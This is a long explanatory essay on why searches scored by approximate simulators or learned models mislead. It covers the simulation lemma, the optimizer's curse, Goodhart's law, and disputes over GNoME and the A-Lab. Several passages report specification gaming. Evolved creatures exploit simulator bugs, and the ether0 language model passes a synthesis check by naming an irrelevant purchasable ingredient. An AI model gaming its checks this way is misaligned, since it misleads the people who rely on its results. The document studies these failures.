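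During the search, a simulator scored each formula by replaying records of past jobs and machines. The winning formula also did better than the existing rule on recent records that the search had not used. Future jobs could still differ from past ones, so this did not prove the formula would work. Google then introduced it across all its data centres, and measurements there confirmed the benefit. On average, it keeps 0.7% of the company's computing resources from being wasted.

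The scheduling rule is more direct evidence than AlphaZero that search in an approximate simulator can produce something useful in the real world. But the conditions were unusually good. The simulator used detailed records of the system it represented, and Google could measure the outcome on that system. A bad formula would have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to a machine unable to run it, because the scheduler excluded such machines beforehand.

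Even in mathematics, where the check can be exact, people have to work out what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how experts use AlphaEvolve, describes them spending many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve needs a program that scores candidates to guide its search, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand.

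## What search does with a model's errors

Simulators of natural systems are usually based on much less information than the one that scored AlphaEvolve's scheduling formulas. A groundwater model, for example, predicts how water and anything dissolved in it will move through rock that nobody can see. Engineers use such models to decide where to drill wells and to judge whether buried waste will stay in place.

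### Where the errors come from

Some errors are already in the theory. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, describe models of how water reacts with rock. Many rocks show signs that these reactions have not reached equilibrium, but modellers commonly assume they have, because nobody has measured how fast many of them go. Modellers also idealise some minerals as chemically pure, knowing that they are mixtures, because they lack the data for anything better.

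Other errors come from averaging and measurement. Water winds between grains of rock at many speeds, but the model uses one average velocity for each block, which may be metres or kilometres across. The modeller also has to enter how easily water passes through each block, but field measurements usually cover much smaller volumes of rock, and most blocks have no measurement. The starting conditions, such as where a pollutant is today, are uncertain for the same reason.

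Discretisation adds errors even when the equations are perfect. The simplest way to simulate motion, Euler's method, calculates the current speed and force and treats both as constant until the next time step. A weight on a frictionless spring, for example, should keep the same energy forever. If it takes 6.3 seconds to swing back and forth and the time step is a tenth of a second, Euler's method adds 1% to its energy at every step, so after ten seconds the weight has 2.7 times the energy it started with. The error is larger for faster motion. With the same time step, a weight that swings back and forth ten times as often doubles its energy at every step.

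### Checking the code and checking the equations

Engineers check a simulator in two ways, called verification and validation. Verification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, means checking whether the code carries out the intended method and whether its output is close to the true solution of the equations. One common technique is to repeat the simulation with smaller time steps. For the spring, halving the step reduces the false energy gain over ten seconds from 170% to 65%, and a step of a hundredth of a second reduces it to about 10%. A result that changes this much can't be trusted, and the programmer can discover this without measuring a real spring.

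Validation, by contrast, tests the equations against observations of the target. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can carry out verification with high confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck.

A model's equations and the method of solving them cannot always be tested separately. The philosopher Eric Winsberg points out that modellers sometimes choose equations that cancel out the errors of discretisation. Neither the equations nor the method would then be right alone. The combination may work well under the conditions for which the modellers adjusted it, but the errors may not cancel elsewhere.

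Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean showing that something is true, which is a stronger sense than engineers use. This is possible in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every part is fixed and known. A groundwater model is open because its predictions depend on uncertain parameters and on assumptions about everything left out. If a prediction fails, the modeller may not be able to tell what is wrong. If it succeeds, the model could still be wrong, because a different model might have made the same prediction or two errors might have cancelled.

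For example, suppose a modeller enters twice the true amount of rain soaking into the ground and makes the rock twice as permeable as it really is. In a steady flow, the extra water drains away faster, so the model would still match the measured water level in every well. But in the model a pollutant would reach a river in 50 years, when it really takes 100.

Modellers often tune a model's parameters until it matches some of the data, then test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues report that the test usually fails at first, so the modellers adjust the model further and the test becomes part of the tuning. Even a good match with the past can hide an error that matters later. If a model exaggerates the growth of some quantity by 0.1% a year, it will be only 2% too high after 20 years, which the measurements may be too rough to reveal. After 1,000 years it will be too high by a factor of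 2.7. Oreskes and colleagues were writing partly about the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where such timescales matter.

One reply is that the argument applies equally to eclipse predictions, which people rightly trust. Oreskes and colleagues accept that it rules out verifying any scientific hypothesis. Rykiel (1996) found similar disagreement among ecologists, some of whom considered validation essential and others impossible. Much of the disagreement depends on what "validation" means. Engineers who validate a model usually claim only that it is good enough for a particular purpose. The groundwater model with two cancelling errors may predict next year's water table well enough, even though it is useless for predicting when a pollutant will arrive. Oreskes and colleagues also accept that many varied observations can make a model more probable.

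This reply is convincing when the purpose stays the same, but search makes that harder because it looks for unusual candidates. Engineers may have tested a simulator on a hundred ordinary designs, and the search may then return the most extreme of a million.

### How small errors build up

The simulation lemma limits how far errors in a simulator can distort the value of a policy. Suppose an agent can earn a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, without end, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by *g*. With *g* = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now. A policy's value is the expected total of these discounted rewards. The maximum value, *V*, is 1/(1 − *g*), which is 100 when *g* = 0.99.

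Now suppose the simulator has the correct rewards but slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next. For any state and action, add up the differences between the true and simulated probabilities of each possible next state, ignoring their signs. This total is the L1 distance. If a machine has a 99.5% chance of surviving the next step and the simulator gives it 100%, the chances of survival and breakdown are each wrong by 0.005, so the distance is 0.01. Let *e* be the largest such distance for any state and action. In the form given by *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), the lemma then implies that the value of any fixed policy in the simulator differs from its value in the target by at most:

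*g* · *e* · *V* / (2(1 − *g*))

For *g* = 0.99, *e* = 0.01 and *V* = 100, this is 49.5, nearly half of the maximum value.

An error of half a percentage point can have such a large effect because it can recur at every step. In one step, the simulator assigns at most 0.5% of the probability to the wrong states. In the worst case, those states are worth 100 and the right ones are worth nothing, so the error after one step of discounting is 0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495. With this discount, an error repeated at every step adds up to 100 times its size, which gives 49.5.

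A longer horizon adds steps at which the model can go wrong and increases the future reward that can be lost each time. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the limit therefore grows with the square of the effective horizon. If *g* rises to 0.995, which doubles the horizon, the limit rises to 199 out of a maximum of 200. Errors in the rewards matter much less. In the original example, an error of 0.01 in every reward would change the value by at most 1.

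*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that the usual formula sets the limit too high. The formula allows the simulator to misplace another 0.5% of the total probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. Correcting this lowers the limit from 49.5 to 33.1.

No general limit can be lower than that, because the machine from the example reaches it. In the simulator, the machine earns 1 at every step and never breaks, so it is worth 100. If it has a 0.5% chance of breaking permanently at each step, it is worth 66.9.

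This is a worst case because all the errors are in the same direction and a single breakdown ends all future reward. If someone could repair the machine within one step, the same error in the probabilities would change its value by only about 0.5. Many real systems recover from small disturbances, so a simulator of them can be far more accurate than the lemma guarantees.

The lemma applies to a policy chosen in advance, but an agent trained in the simulator adopts whatever policy does best there. The simulator may undervalue the policy that is best in reality and overvalue the one the agent picks. Lobel and Parr show that the agent's loss can therefore be up to twice the limit for a single policy, or 66.2 in this example.

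The lemma also assumes that the error is at most *e* everywhere, but a simulator learned from data may be accurate only where there are data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma, which adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. This term is large when an agent finds a novel policy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better mathematics can't tighten the limit much, so any improvement has to come from training simulators differently.

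In AlphaZero's chess simulator, *e* was zero. The limit is then zero too, however long the game.

### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

A search picks the candidate with the highest score, and a candidate can score high because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen candidate therefore tends to be worth less than its score, even if the scores are right on average.

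*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2020) reproduces a simple example. Three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

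The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. For true values one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler originally reported an expected disappointment of 0.22, but their simulation contained an error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the figure to 0.54.

A computer search may compare a million candidates instead of three. Suppose that their true values have a standard normal distribution, which means that they average zero with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the simulator's errors have the same distribution and don't depend on the true values. The properties of the normal distribution then give these averages for the winner:

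| Candidates | True value if the simulator is exact | Score if the simulator has errors | True value if the simulator has errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

True values and errors vary equally here, so on average half of a high score is true value and half is error. More search still helps, since the top-scoring candidate is worth 2.3 in a search of a thousand and 3.4 in a search of a million. But the overestimate grows too, from 2.3 to 3.4. The errors also increase the number of candidates needed to find one worth 3.2, from a thousand with an exact simulator to several hundred thousand with the flawed one.

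Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which combine each score with what is already known about such candidates. In this example, this halves every score, which corrects the overestimate of the winner's value but doesn't change which candidate wins. The adjustment can change the choice if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose a familiar design scores 4, and an unfamiliar one scores 5 but has errors with twice the standard deviation. The adjusted scores are 2 and 1, so the familiar design is the better choice.

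A new, independent measurement of the winner also removes the overestimate, because the search did not select the winner for doing well on it. Google's measurements of the scheduling formula in its data centres had this advantage over the scores from the search.

The calculation assumes that candidates' errors are independent, but similar candidates often share errors. An error that affects all candidates equally doesn't change the ranking. But if a simulator overrates everything made of one material, a search can fill its list of winners with that material, and testing more candidates in the simulator won't correct the mistake.

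### When extreme errors are common

Normal errors of extreme size are extraordinarily rare, which is why more search kept helping. Some distributions have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values become rare much more slowly. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved what happens to the true value of the winner as the number of candidates grows without limit. Their theorem requires that the errors don't depend on the true values, and that true values have a maximum which some candidates come arbitrarily close to. It also requires the tail of the error distribution to settle into a regular pattern. The outcome then depends on that tail:

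| Distribution of errors | How much rarer is an error of 11 than one of 10? | How much rarer is an error of 101 than one of 100? | True value of the winner as search grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36,000 times | about 4 × 10⁴³ times | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | Rises, then levels off |
| Power law (density proportional to 1/*x*⁴) | 1.5 times | 1.04 times | Eventually returns to the average |

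The middle columns, worked out here for a standard normal distribution and a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, explain the last one. Suppose a candidate scores 101. It might be good, worth 1 with an error of 100, or mediocre, worth 0 with an error of 101. The second explanation is almost impossible compared with the first if errors are normal, but nearly as likely if they follow the power law. Under the power law, an extremely high score therefore carries almost no information about the candidate, and picking the highest scorer is no better than picking at random.

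The largest heavy-tailed error also grows quickly with the number of candidates. A formula in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) implies that, under this power law, it typically grows tenfold when the number of candidates rises a thousandfold. If errors are normal, going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the largest error only from about 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations.

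High average accuracy does not prevent this. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculated an example in which true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors had a standard deviation only 1/256 as large. Because the errors followed a power law, stricter selection at first raised the average true value, then sharply lowered it back to its level without selection. This is a strong form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

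True values don't need a maximum for this to happen. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered selecting every candidate whose score exceeds some threshold, and then raising the threshold indefinitely. They proved that the average true value of the selected candidates falls back to the overall average under three conditions:

- The errors are independent of the true values, which have a finite average.
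- The errors are subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them is nearly always responsible for it.
- The errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values.

If a few candidates are far better than the rest, true values can have a heavier tail than the model's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that in that case, if both follow power laws, the score becomes an excellent guide among the top candidates. So a search for rare, very large successes can tolerate errors that would ruin a search for small improvements.

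Even normally distributed errors can make search harmful if they are larger for bad candidates. Suppose half of all designs are good, worth 1, and the simulator's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are worthless, and the simulator models them less accurately, with a standard deviation of 2. A good design outscores a bad one about 69% of the time. But among 1,000 designs, the top-scoring good one typically scores about 2.5 and the top-scoring bad one about 6. The search will nearly always choose a worthless design, while a random choice would be good half the time. Gui and colleagues proved a general version of this result, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) likewise finds that a search using normally distributed scores can favor incorrect answers when their scores vary more than those of correct ones.

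The evidence on how often this happens comes mostly from reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers. Kwa and colleagues found that one such model's scores on 16,000 generated texts were approximately normal, with no sign of heavy tails. Gui and colleagues found, in public data with 32 answers to each question, that selecting from more answers rarely made the chosen ones worse, and only in code generation. But neither study tested a simulator of a physical system, and 32 candidates are too few to reveal an error that affects only one in a million. A simulator can pass a small trial and still fail in a large search, because such an error has a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000 candidates and a 63% chance of appearing among a million.

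### Creatures that exploited their simulators

Programmers have seen searches find rare errors since at least the 1990s. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who breed designs in a computer by repeatedly copying the highest scorers with small random changes. In 1994 Karl Sims used this method to evolve virtual creatures made of connected blocks. When he rewarded them for swimming, some reached impossible speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies.

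Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary movements. But like the fast spring, the twitching parts gained energy from the errors at each time step, and the creatures used that energy to propel themselves. Selection for speed exposed a problem that normal swimming would never have revealed, because the errors made creatures faster.

In later work by Cheney and colleagues, soft-bodied robots evolved to make their simulator less accurate. To save computing time, the program used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells back out, which let the robots vibrate quickly across the floor.

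A simulator's errors can be largest for the worst designs. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the pressure on the cable that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost immediately got near-perfect scores. Some designs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or pilot and gave perfect scores to designs that would have been disastrous.

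Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often searches go wrong this way. The researchers also point out that when a search exploits a bug, it helps programmers find it. After Sims fixed his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

These errors were relatively easy to recognise because the researchers knew roughly how fast a creature can swim and how hard it is to stop a bomber. They could also find the faults without new observations of water or aircraft, because the faults were in the code or the time steps. An error in the equations or their parameters can be much harder to notice. The groundwater model with its two cancelling errors would pass every check of its code and match the existing wells, but it would overestimate how much water a new well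 could supply. People using it to search for the best place to drill would not discover this until someone started pumping.

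## Physics and chemistry

Some domains have far more reliable models than others. Astronomers can rely on an eclipse table for centuries ahead, but engineers may not be able to rely on a groundwater model even for the next well they drill.

### From planets to cells

Orbital mechanics is the easiest case. The solar system has few large bodies, gravity is nearly the only force that noticeably affects their motion, and astronomers have recorded their positions for centuries.

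Fluids are harder to simulate, even though engineers trust the equations. Air and water swirl in eddies of many sizes, and a simulation that follows the smallest ones needs a very fine grid. The number of grid points grows roughly as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, which compares a flow's momentum with its internal friction. Simulating air that moves ten times as fast over the same wing therefore takes about 180 times as many points. No computer can simulate the smallest eddies around a whole airliner, so engineers replace the small eddies with a formula fitted to measurements. The formula may fail for a wing unlike those in the measurements.

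Physicists also know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal, but they can't solve it exactly for more than a few electrons. The full description has three coordinates for every electron, so with ten grid points per coordinate, ten electrons would take 10³⁰ numbers. Density functional theory (DFT) works instead with the density of electrons at each point in space. The density has three coordinates however many electrons there are, so the same grid would take 1,000 numbers. The theory is exact in principle, but one of its terms has no known exact form. Physicists use approximations of that term, called functionals, and choose between them by weighing accuracy against computing time.

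Kirklin and colleagues (2015), in *The Open Quantum Materials Database*, compared DFT energies with measurements of the energy released when compounds form. The two differed by 96 meV per atom on average. An meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and thermal energy at room temperature is about 25 meV. Some of the disagreement comes from experimental error, since separate measurements of the same compound differed by 82 meV per atom on average.

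Biologists have no set of equations for a whole living cell that they could trust even with unlimited computing power. A yeast cell contains tens of millions of protein molecules, and they don't know what all its proteins do, let alone how fast each reaction goes.

### What a good theory can still hide

Computation can reveal new facts about the world, not just about a model, if the theory holds in the case at hand. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet. Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position on the first night he looked.

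Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to Mercury, whose orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, and proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Vulcan doesn't exist. Newton's theory was accurate enough for Uranus but not for Mercury, and Le Verrier couldn't have discovered this difference from his calculations.

Other discoveries, such as OpenAI's 2026 proofs about Yang–Mills theory and the Navier–Stokes equations, concern only the theory. The Yang–Mills proof would still be valid if experiments had contradicted the theory.

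DFT calculations have led to discoveries more like that of Neptune. According to a 2025 news feature in Nature, scientists have used DFT to predict very strong magnets and unusual superconductors that laboratories then made. Those researchers studied a limited number of candidates closely, whereas DeepMind considered more than a billion when it applied machine learning to the problem.

### How GNoME searched for crystals

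A crystal with low energy can still decompose if some mixture of other compounds has even lower energy. Suppose the pure elements A and B have zero energy and the compound AB has −100 meV per atom. The atoms in a proposed new compound, A₃B, could instead form AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each, for an average of −50 meV per atom. A₃B is stable only if its energy is lower than that. On a graph of energy against composition, the lowest energies that any compound or mixture can reach form a boundary called the convex hull, and stable compounds lie on it.

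Whether a candidate looks stable depends on the calculated energies of its competitors as well as its own. If a calculation wrongly puts AB at −70 instead of −100, the threshold for A₃B rises to −35, and a candidate at −40 looks stable when it isn't.

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe GNoME, a set of neural networks that predict a crystal's energy far faster than DFT. They first trained the networks on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results. They then generated more than a billion candidate structures by swapping some or all of the elements in known crystals for others. In a second method, they started from chemical formulas alone, and a program tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms in each formula that the network rated as promising.

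DFT calculations tested the network's predictions for the most promising candidates, and the network trained on the results before the next round. Among candidates chosen by structure, the share that were stable according to DFT rose from under 6% in the first rounds to over 80% after six rounds. Among those chosen by formula, it rose from under 3% to 33%.

GNoME's training loop is close to AlphaZero's, with DFT in place of the tree search. But AlphaZero's predictions were also trained to match the results of real games, while GNoME's were trained only to match DFT. The final network's average error of 11 meV per atom is measured against DFT, not real crystals, and more rounds of training could only bring its predictions closer to DFT.

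The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in existing databases. When the new structures were also compared with each other, 381,000 remained on the convex hull. Merchant and colleagues called this an order-of-magnitude expansion in known stable materials.

The first of two kinds of check was to recalculate some of the crystals with a more accurate functional, in case the search had exploited errors in the usual one. Of the crystals with two or three elements, 84% were still stable, compared with 90% for the Materials Project. We would expect a gap like this from the optimiser's curse, but it is small. However, the check could not reveal errors that both functionals share.

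The second check used real crystals. GNoME started from databases as they stood in March 2021, and experimenters kept making new compounds after that. Merchant and colleagues found that other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures in GNoME's results. These are successes, but a success rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody has tried to make most of the other 380,000.

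### What the A-Lab made

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* on the same day as the GNoME paper. It describes the A-Lab, a laboratory that could test such predictions without people. They reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The targets came from the Materials Project, and the researchers cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. For each one, language models trained on tens of thousands of published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Other neural networks used the X-ray pattern to identify the compounds in the product. If less than half of the product was the target, another program used the reactions observed so far to suggest a better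 recipe.

The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and the researchers blamed slow reactions for 11 of them and errors in the DFT calculations for three. Every attempt to make one of those three, La₅Mn₅O₁₆, produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists have made LaMnO₃ many times, but DFT places it 120 meV per atom above the hull. Because the calculations wrongly ruled out this main competitor, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ looked stable, as A₃B did in the example.

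The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* reports that calculated stability also had no clear correlation with whether a target was successfully made. All the targets were on or very near the convex hull, so the result does not show how well DFT rules out compounds that cannot realistically be made.

### Ordered predictions and disordered crystals

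The more serious dispute was about what the A-Lab had made when it succeeded. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, doubted the results soon after publication, and Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, set out his group's case together with chemists at Princeton. They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials at all. They found problems with 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes:

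| Problem | Compounds affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure fitted to the data isn't the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ is an example of the most common problem. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, regularly repeating positions. This order would add peaks to the X-ray pattern, including one near 21°, but the A-Lab's pattern lacks them. Chemists had already spent years studying mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which combine in any proportion, with the two metals scattered at random over the same positions. The spacing between atoms changes steadily with the proportion of each oxide. The repeating unit is 4.214 ångströms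 wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's sample it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the first value to the second, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms to every nickel atom.

Five other products were probably disordered lead–antimony oxides, related to the pigment Naples yellow, that chemists had reported in the 1980s. In some of these, X-rays could not have shown whether the tin and antimony atoms were disordered, because the two elements have 50 and 51 electrons and scatter X-rays almost identically.

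DFT misses disorder because it usually calculates the energy of one repeating arrangement at absolute zero, while chemists make these compounds in furnaces. At high temperatures, entropy also helps stabilize a crystal, and it is greater when the atoms can be arranged in many ways. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, entropy lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 1,000 °C, this is 76 meV per position.

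One of GNoME's predicted crystals, TbSmSeO₂, places terbium and samarium on separate positions. These elements make up two of every five atoms, so at about 1,000 °C the entropy from mixing them at random would lower the free energy by about 30 meV per atom. Keeping them apart probably lowers the energy by much less, because their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. GNoME leaves out the mixing entropy, whose contribution here is almost three times GNoME's average error of 11 meV per atom. This contribution always favours disorder, so averaging over more crystals doesn't cancel it.

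Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found this problem throughout GNoME's list. They picked ten of its 384,870 stable structures at random and could trace every one to a structure type already in the database of known inorganic crystals, usually a more symmetrical one. The four most common symmetry groups in GNoME's list, which account for about a third of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common groups among known crystals lacks a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of those crystals. Forcing similar atoms onto separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry in this way.

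This comparison revealed a systematic error in hundreds of thousands of predictions without anyone having to make new crystals, because chemists had already measured so many.

Cheetham and Seshadri also objected that more than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements so scarce that a useful material could hardly include them. They noted that one entry, TbSmF₃₀, contains whole molecules of fluorine gas, which DFT handles badly. They also argued that a compound should count as a material only once it has shown some use. This last objection is partly about the definition of "material", and Merchant and colleagues had claimed that their crystals were stable, not that they were useful. But they called the crystals materials, and most of the publicity was about batteries and electronics.

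### Replies, a correction and later tests

DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the GNoME paper (*Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI*). But Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author of the paper who had left the company by the time Nature interviewed him, accepted that many of the ordered structures would probably turn out to be disordered. He described GNoME as a signpost to compounds worth investigating. A DeepMind spokesperson pointed to the 700 or so independent matches and to several previously unknown caesium compounds that researchers had made using GNoME's structures as a guide.

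The same article reports that Johannes Margraf, a chemist at the University of Bayreuth, and his colleagues trained a model to predict which compounds would be disordered. It predicted disorder in 80–84% of GNoME's stable crystals. This estimate also comes from a model, but one trained on measurements of real crystals rather than on DFT calculations. A disordered crystal can still be new and useful, but it may not have the properties DFT predicts for the ordered one.

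Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab work, rejected the criticism. He said that the laboratory had made what it claimed, without any recipe, and that researchers normally count a disordered version of a predicted compound as a success.

*Nature* published a correction in January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, write that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After analysing the X-ray patterns again by hand, they confirmed 36 of the other 40 and classed four as inconclusive. The success rate fell from 71% to 63%, and the word "novel" disappeared from the title. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined. That group left out seven samples containing less than 50% of the target and included two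 that people had finished by hand.)

Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis in the correction, so there is now better evidence that the A-Lab's samples contained the compounds it reported, provided that disordered versions count. The correction doesn't address the charge that chemists already knew about those disordered versions. In effect, the A-Lab has shown that robots can use descriptions of similar compounds to work out how to make a given one, which is useful, but its 17 days of work are not evidence that DFT can lead a laboratory to new materials at that rate.

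*Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* reports another independent check, using a program that measures how far a crystal's geometry is from that of every known crystal. Within seconds, the program found close matches for all 43 compounds the A-Lab had originally reported, including those finished by hand. Two of the matches also had the same composition. GNoME has also faced calls for retraction over duplicate structures, according to a news report reposted on an investors' forum under the title *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*.

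### Molecules designed for a score

Drug designers often search for molecules using a score learned from data, and they have run into a related problem. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, split records of which molecules act on certain proteins into two halves. They trained a classifier on the first half and had search programs look for molecules it rated as active. They then scored those molecules with two other classifiers, one trained on the first half from a different random start and one trained on the second half.

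All three classifiers had learned to predict the same property, so they should have agreed about a truly active molecule. But as the search went on, the score it was optimising rose above the other two, so some of the apparent improvement came from quirks of one classifier or its data. This comparison doesn't require making any molecules, but it can't detect an error that all three classifiers share.

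*Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin et al., 2022) qualified this result. It traced the gap to the classifiers rather than the search methods, and found that with better classifiers the chosen molecules scored well on all of them. So the effect isn't inevitable, and the 2019 study is best read as a warning about searching with a weak score. Its split-data test is still an easy way to find out whether a score is weak.

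FutureHouse, a research laboratory in San Francisco, ran into different errors when it trained ether0 in 2025. It used reinforcement learning to train this 24-billion-parameter language model on about 640,000 chemistry problems, most of which ask for a molecule. A program can check exactly whether a molecule has a requested formula, but the model could match the formula with a molecule whose bonds would probably make it too unstable to exist. For questions about synthesis, FutureHouse used another neural network to predict what the proposed ingredients would produce, and checked whether the ingredients were for sale. The model could pass an early version of the for-sale check by listing a purchasable ingredient that took no part in the reaction.

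FutureHouse responded by tightening the rules, for example by rejecting molecules with fragments or rings that don't occur in known compounds. This removes many unrealistic molecules, but it would also reject a workable molecule of a new kind. Go needs no such filter, because a legal move that wins can't be unrealistic.

### AlphaFold learned from measurements

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is probably the best-known success of AI in science, and it learned mostly from laboratory data. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A typical chain could fold in something like 10³⁰⁰ ways, far too many to try one by one.

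AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over three or four decades, according to *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview with Demis Hassabis. The slides for his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), list about 170,000 structures in the public archive. Working out a single structure could take years.

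AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures, without a folding simulator or self-play. It also trained on some of its own predictions, but the network that made them had first learned from measured structures. Those structures contain some measurement error, but unlike the points in Foldit, they came from real proteins.

AlphaFold was also tested on real proteins. In CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. To be useful to experimenters, predictions had to be accurate to about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020, and DeepMind later predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins.

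Hassabis presents AlphaGo and AlphaFold as examples of one method, which is to learn a model of an enormous space of possibilities and use it to find a good answer without trying them all. The description fits, but he also says the method requires plentiful data or a good simulator, and the two systems met that requirement in very different ways. Games of Go can be generated easily and without limit, while AlphaFold depended on decades of other people's experiments. Few questions in biology have a comparable archive of results.

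### The virtual cell

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's static shape, and AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules interact. Hassabis would like to model a pathway of several interacting molecules next, then perhaps a whole yeast cell. With a realistic enough virtual cell, researchers could run exploratory experiments on a computer, orders of magnitude faster than in the laboratory, and use the laboratory to validate the results.

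Simulation is attractive when there are too many possible experiments for any laboratory to run. Yeast, for example, has about 6,000 genes, so there are about 36 billion ways to switch off three of them. Hassabis also conjectures that ordinary computers can efficiently learn any pattern found in nature, because natural systems have a structure that evolved or survived over time. AlphaFold is one example that supports this, since many physicists and biologists would once have doubted that a computer could do what it does.

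Even with an accurate virtual cell, researchers would still have a lot of slow laboratory work to do. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, reports that in most fields researchers are producing ideas faster than anyone can test them. Automated laboratories may speed up testing, but cells would still take time to grow.

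A deeper objection is that exploration in the simulator determines what the laboratory validates. If the laboratory tests only the candidates that score highly in the virtual cell, it will catch drugs whose scores are too high but miss those whose scores are too low, because nobody will make them. Margraf makes the same point about crystals, where a model that ignores disorder gives false negatives as well as false positives. The results would also be a poor basis for correcting the simulator, since they would all come from the few places where its predictions were most favorable.

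Biologists explore partly to find errors in their picture of the cell, as McClintock did with maize. If she had grown only plants chosen using a simulator in which genes could not move, she might never have had a reason to look for genes that do. Researchers could guard against this by reserving some laboratory time for experiments chosen at random or experiments whose outcomes the simulator predicts with low confidence. But this exploration would take as long as it does now.

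## Games with human partners, and society

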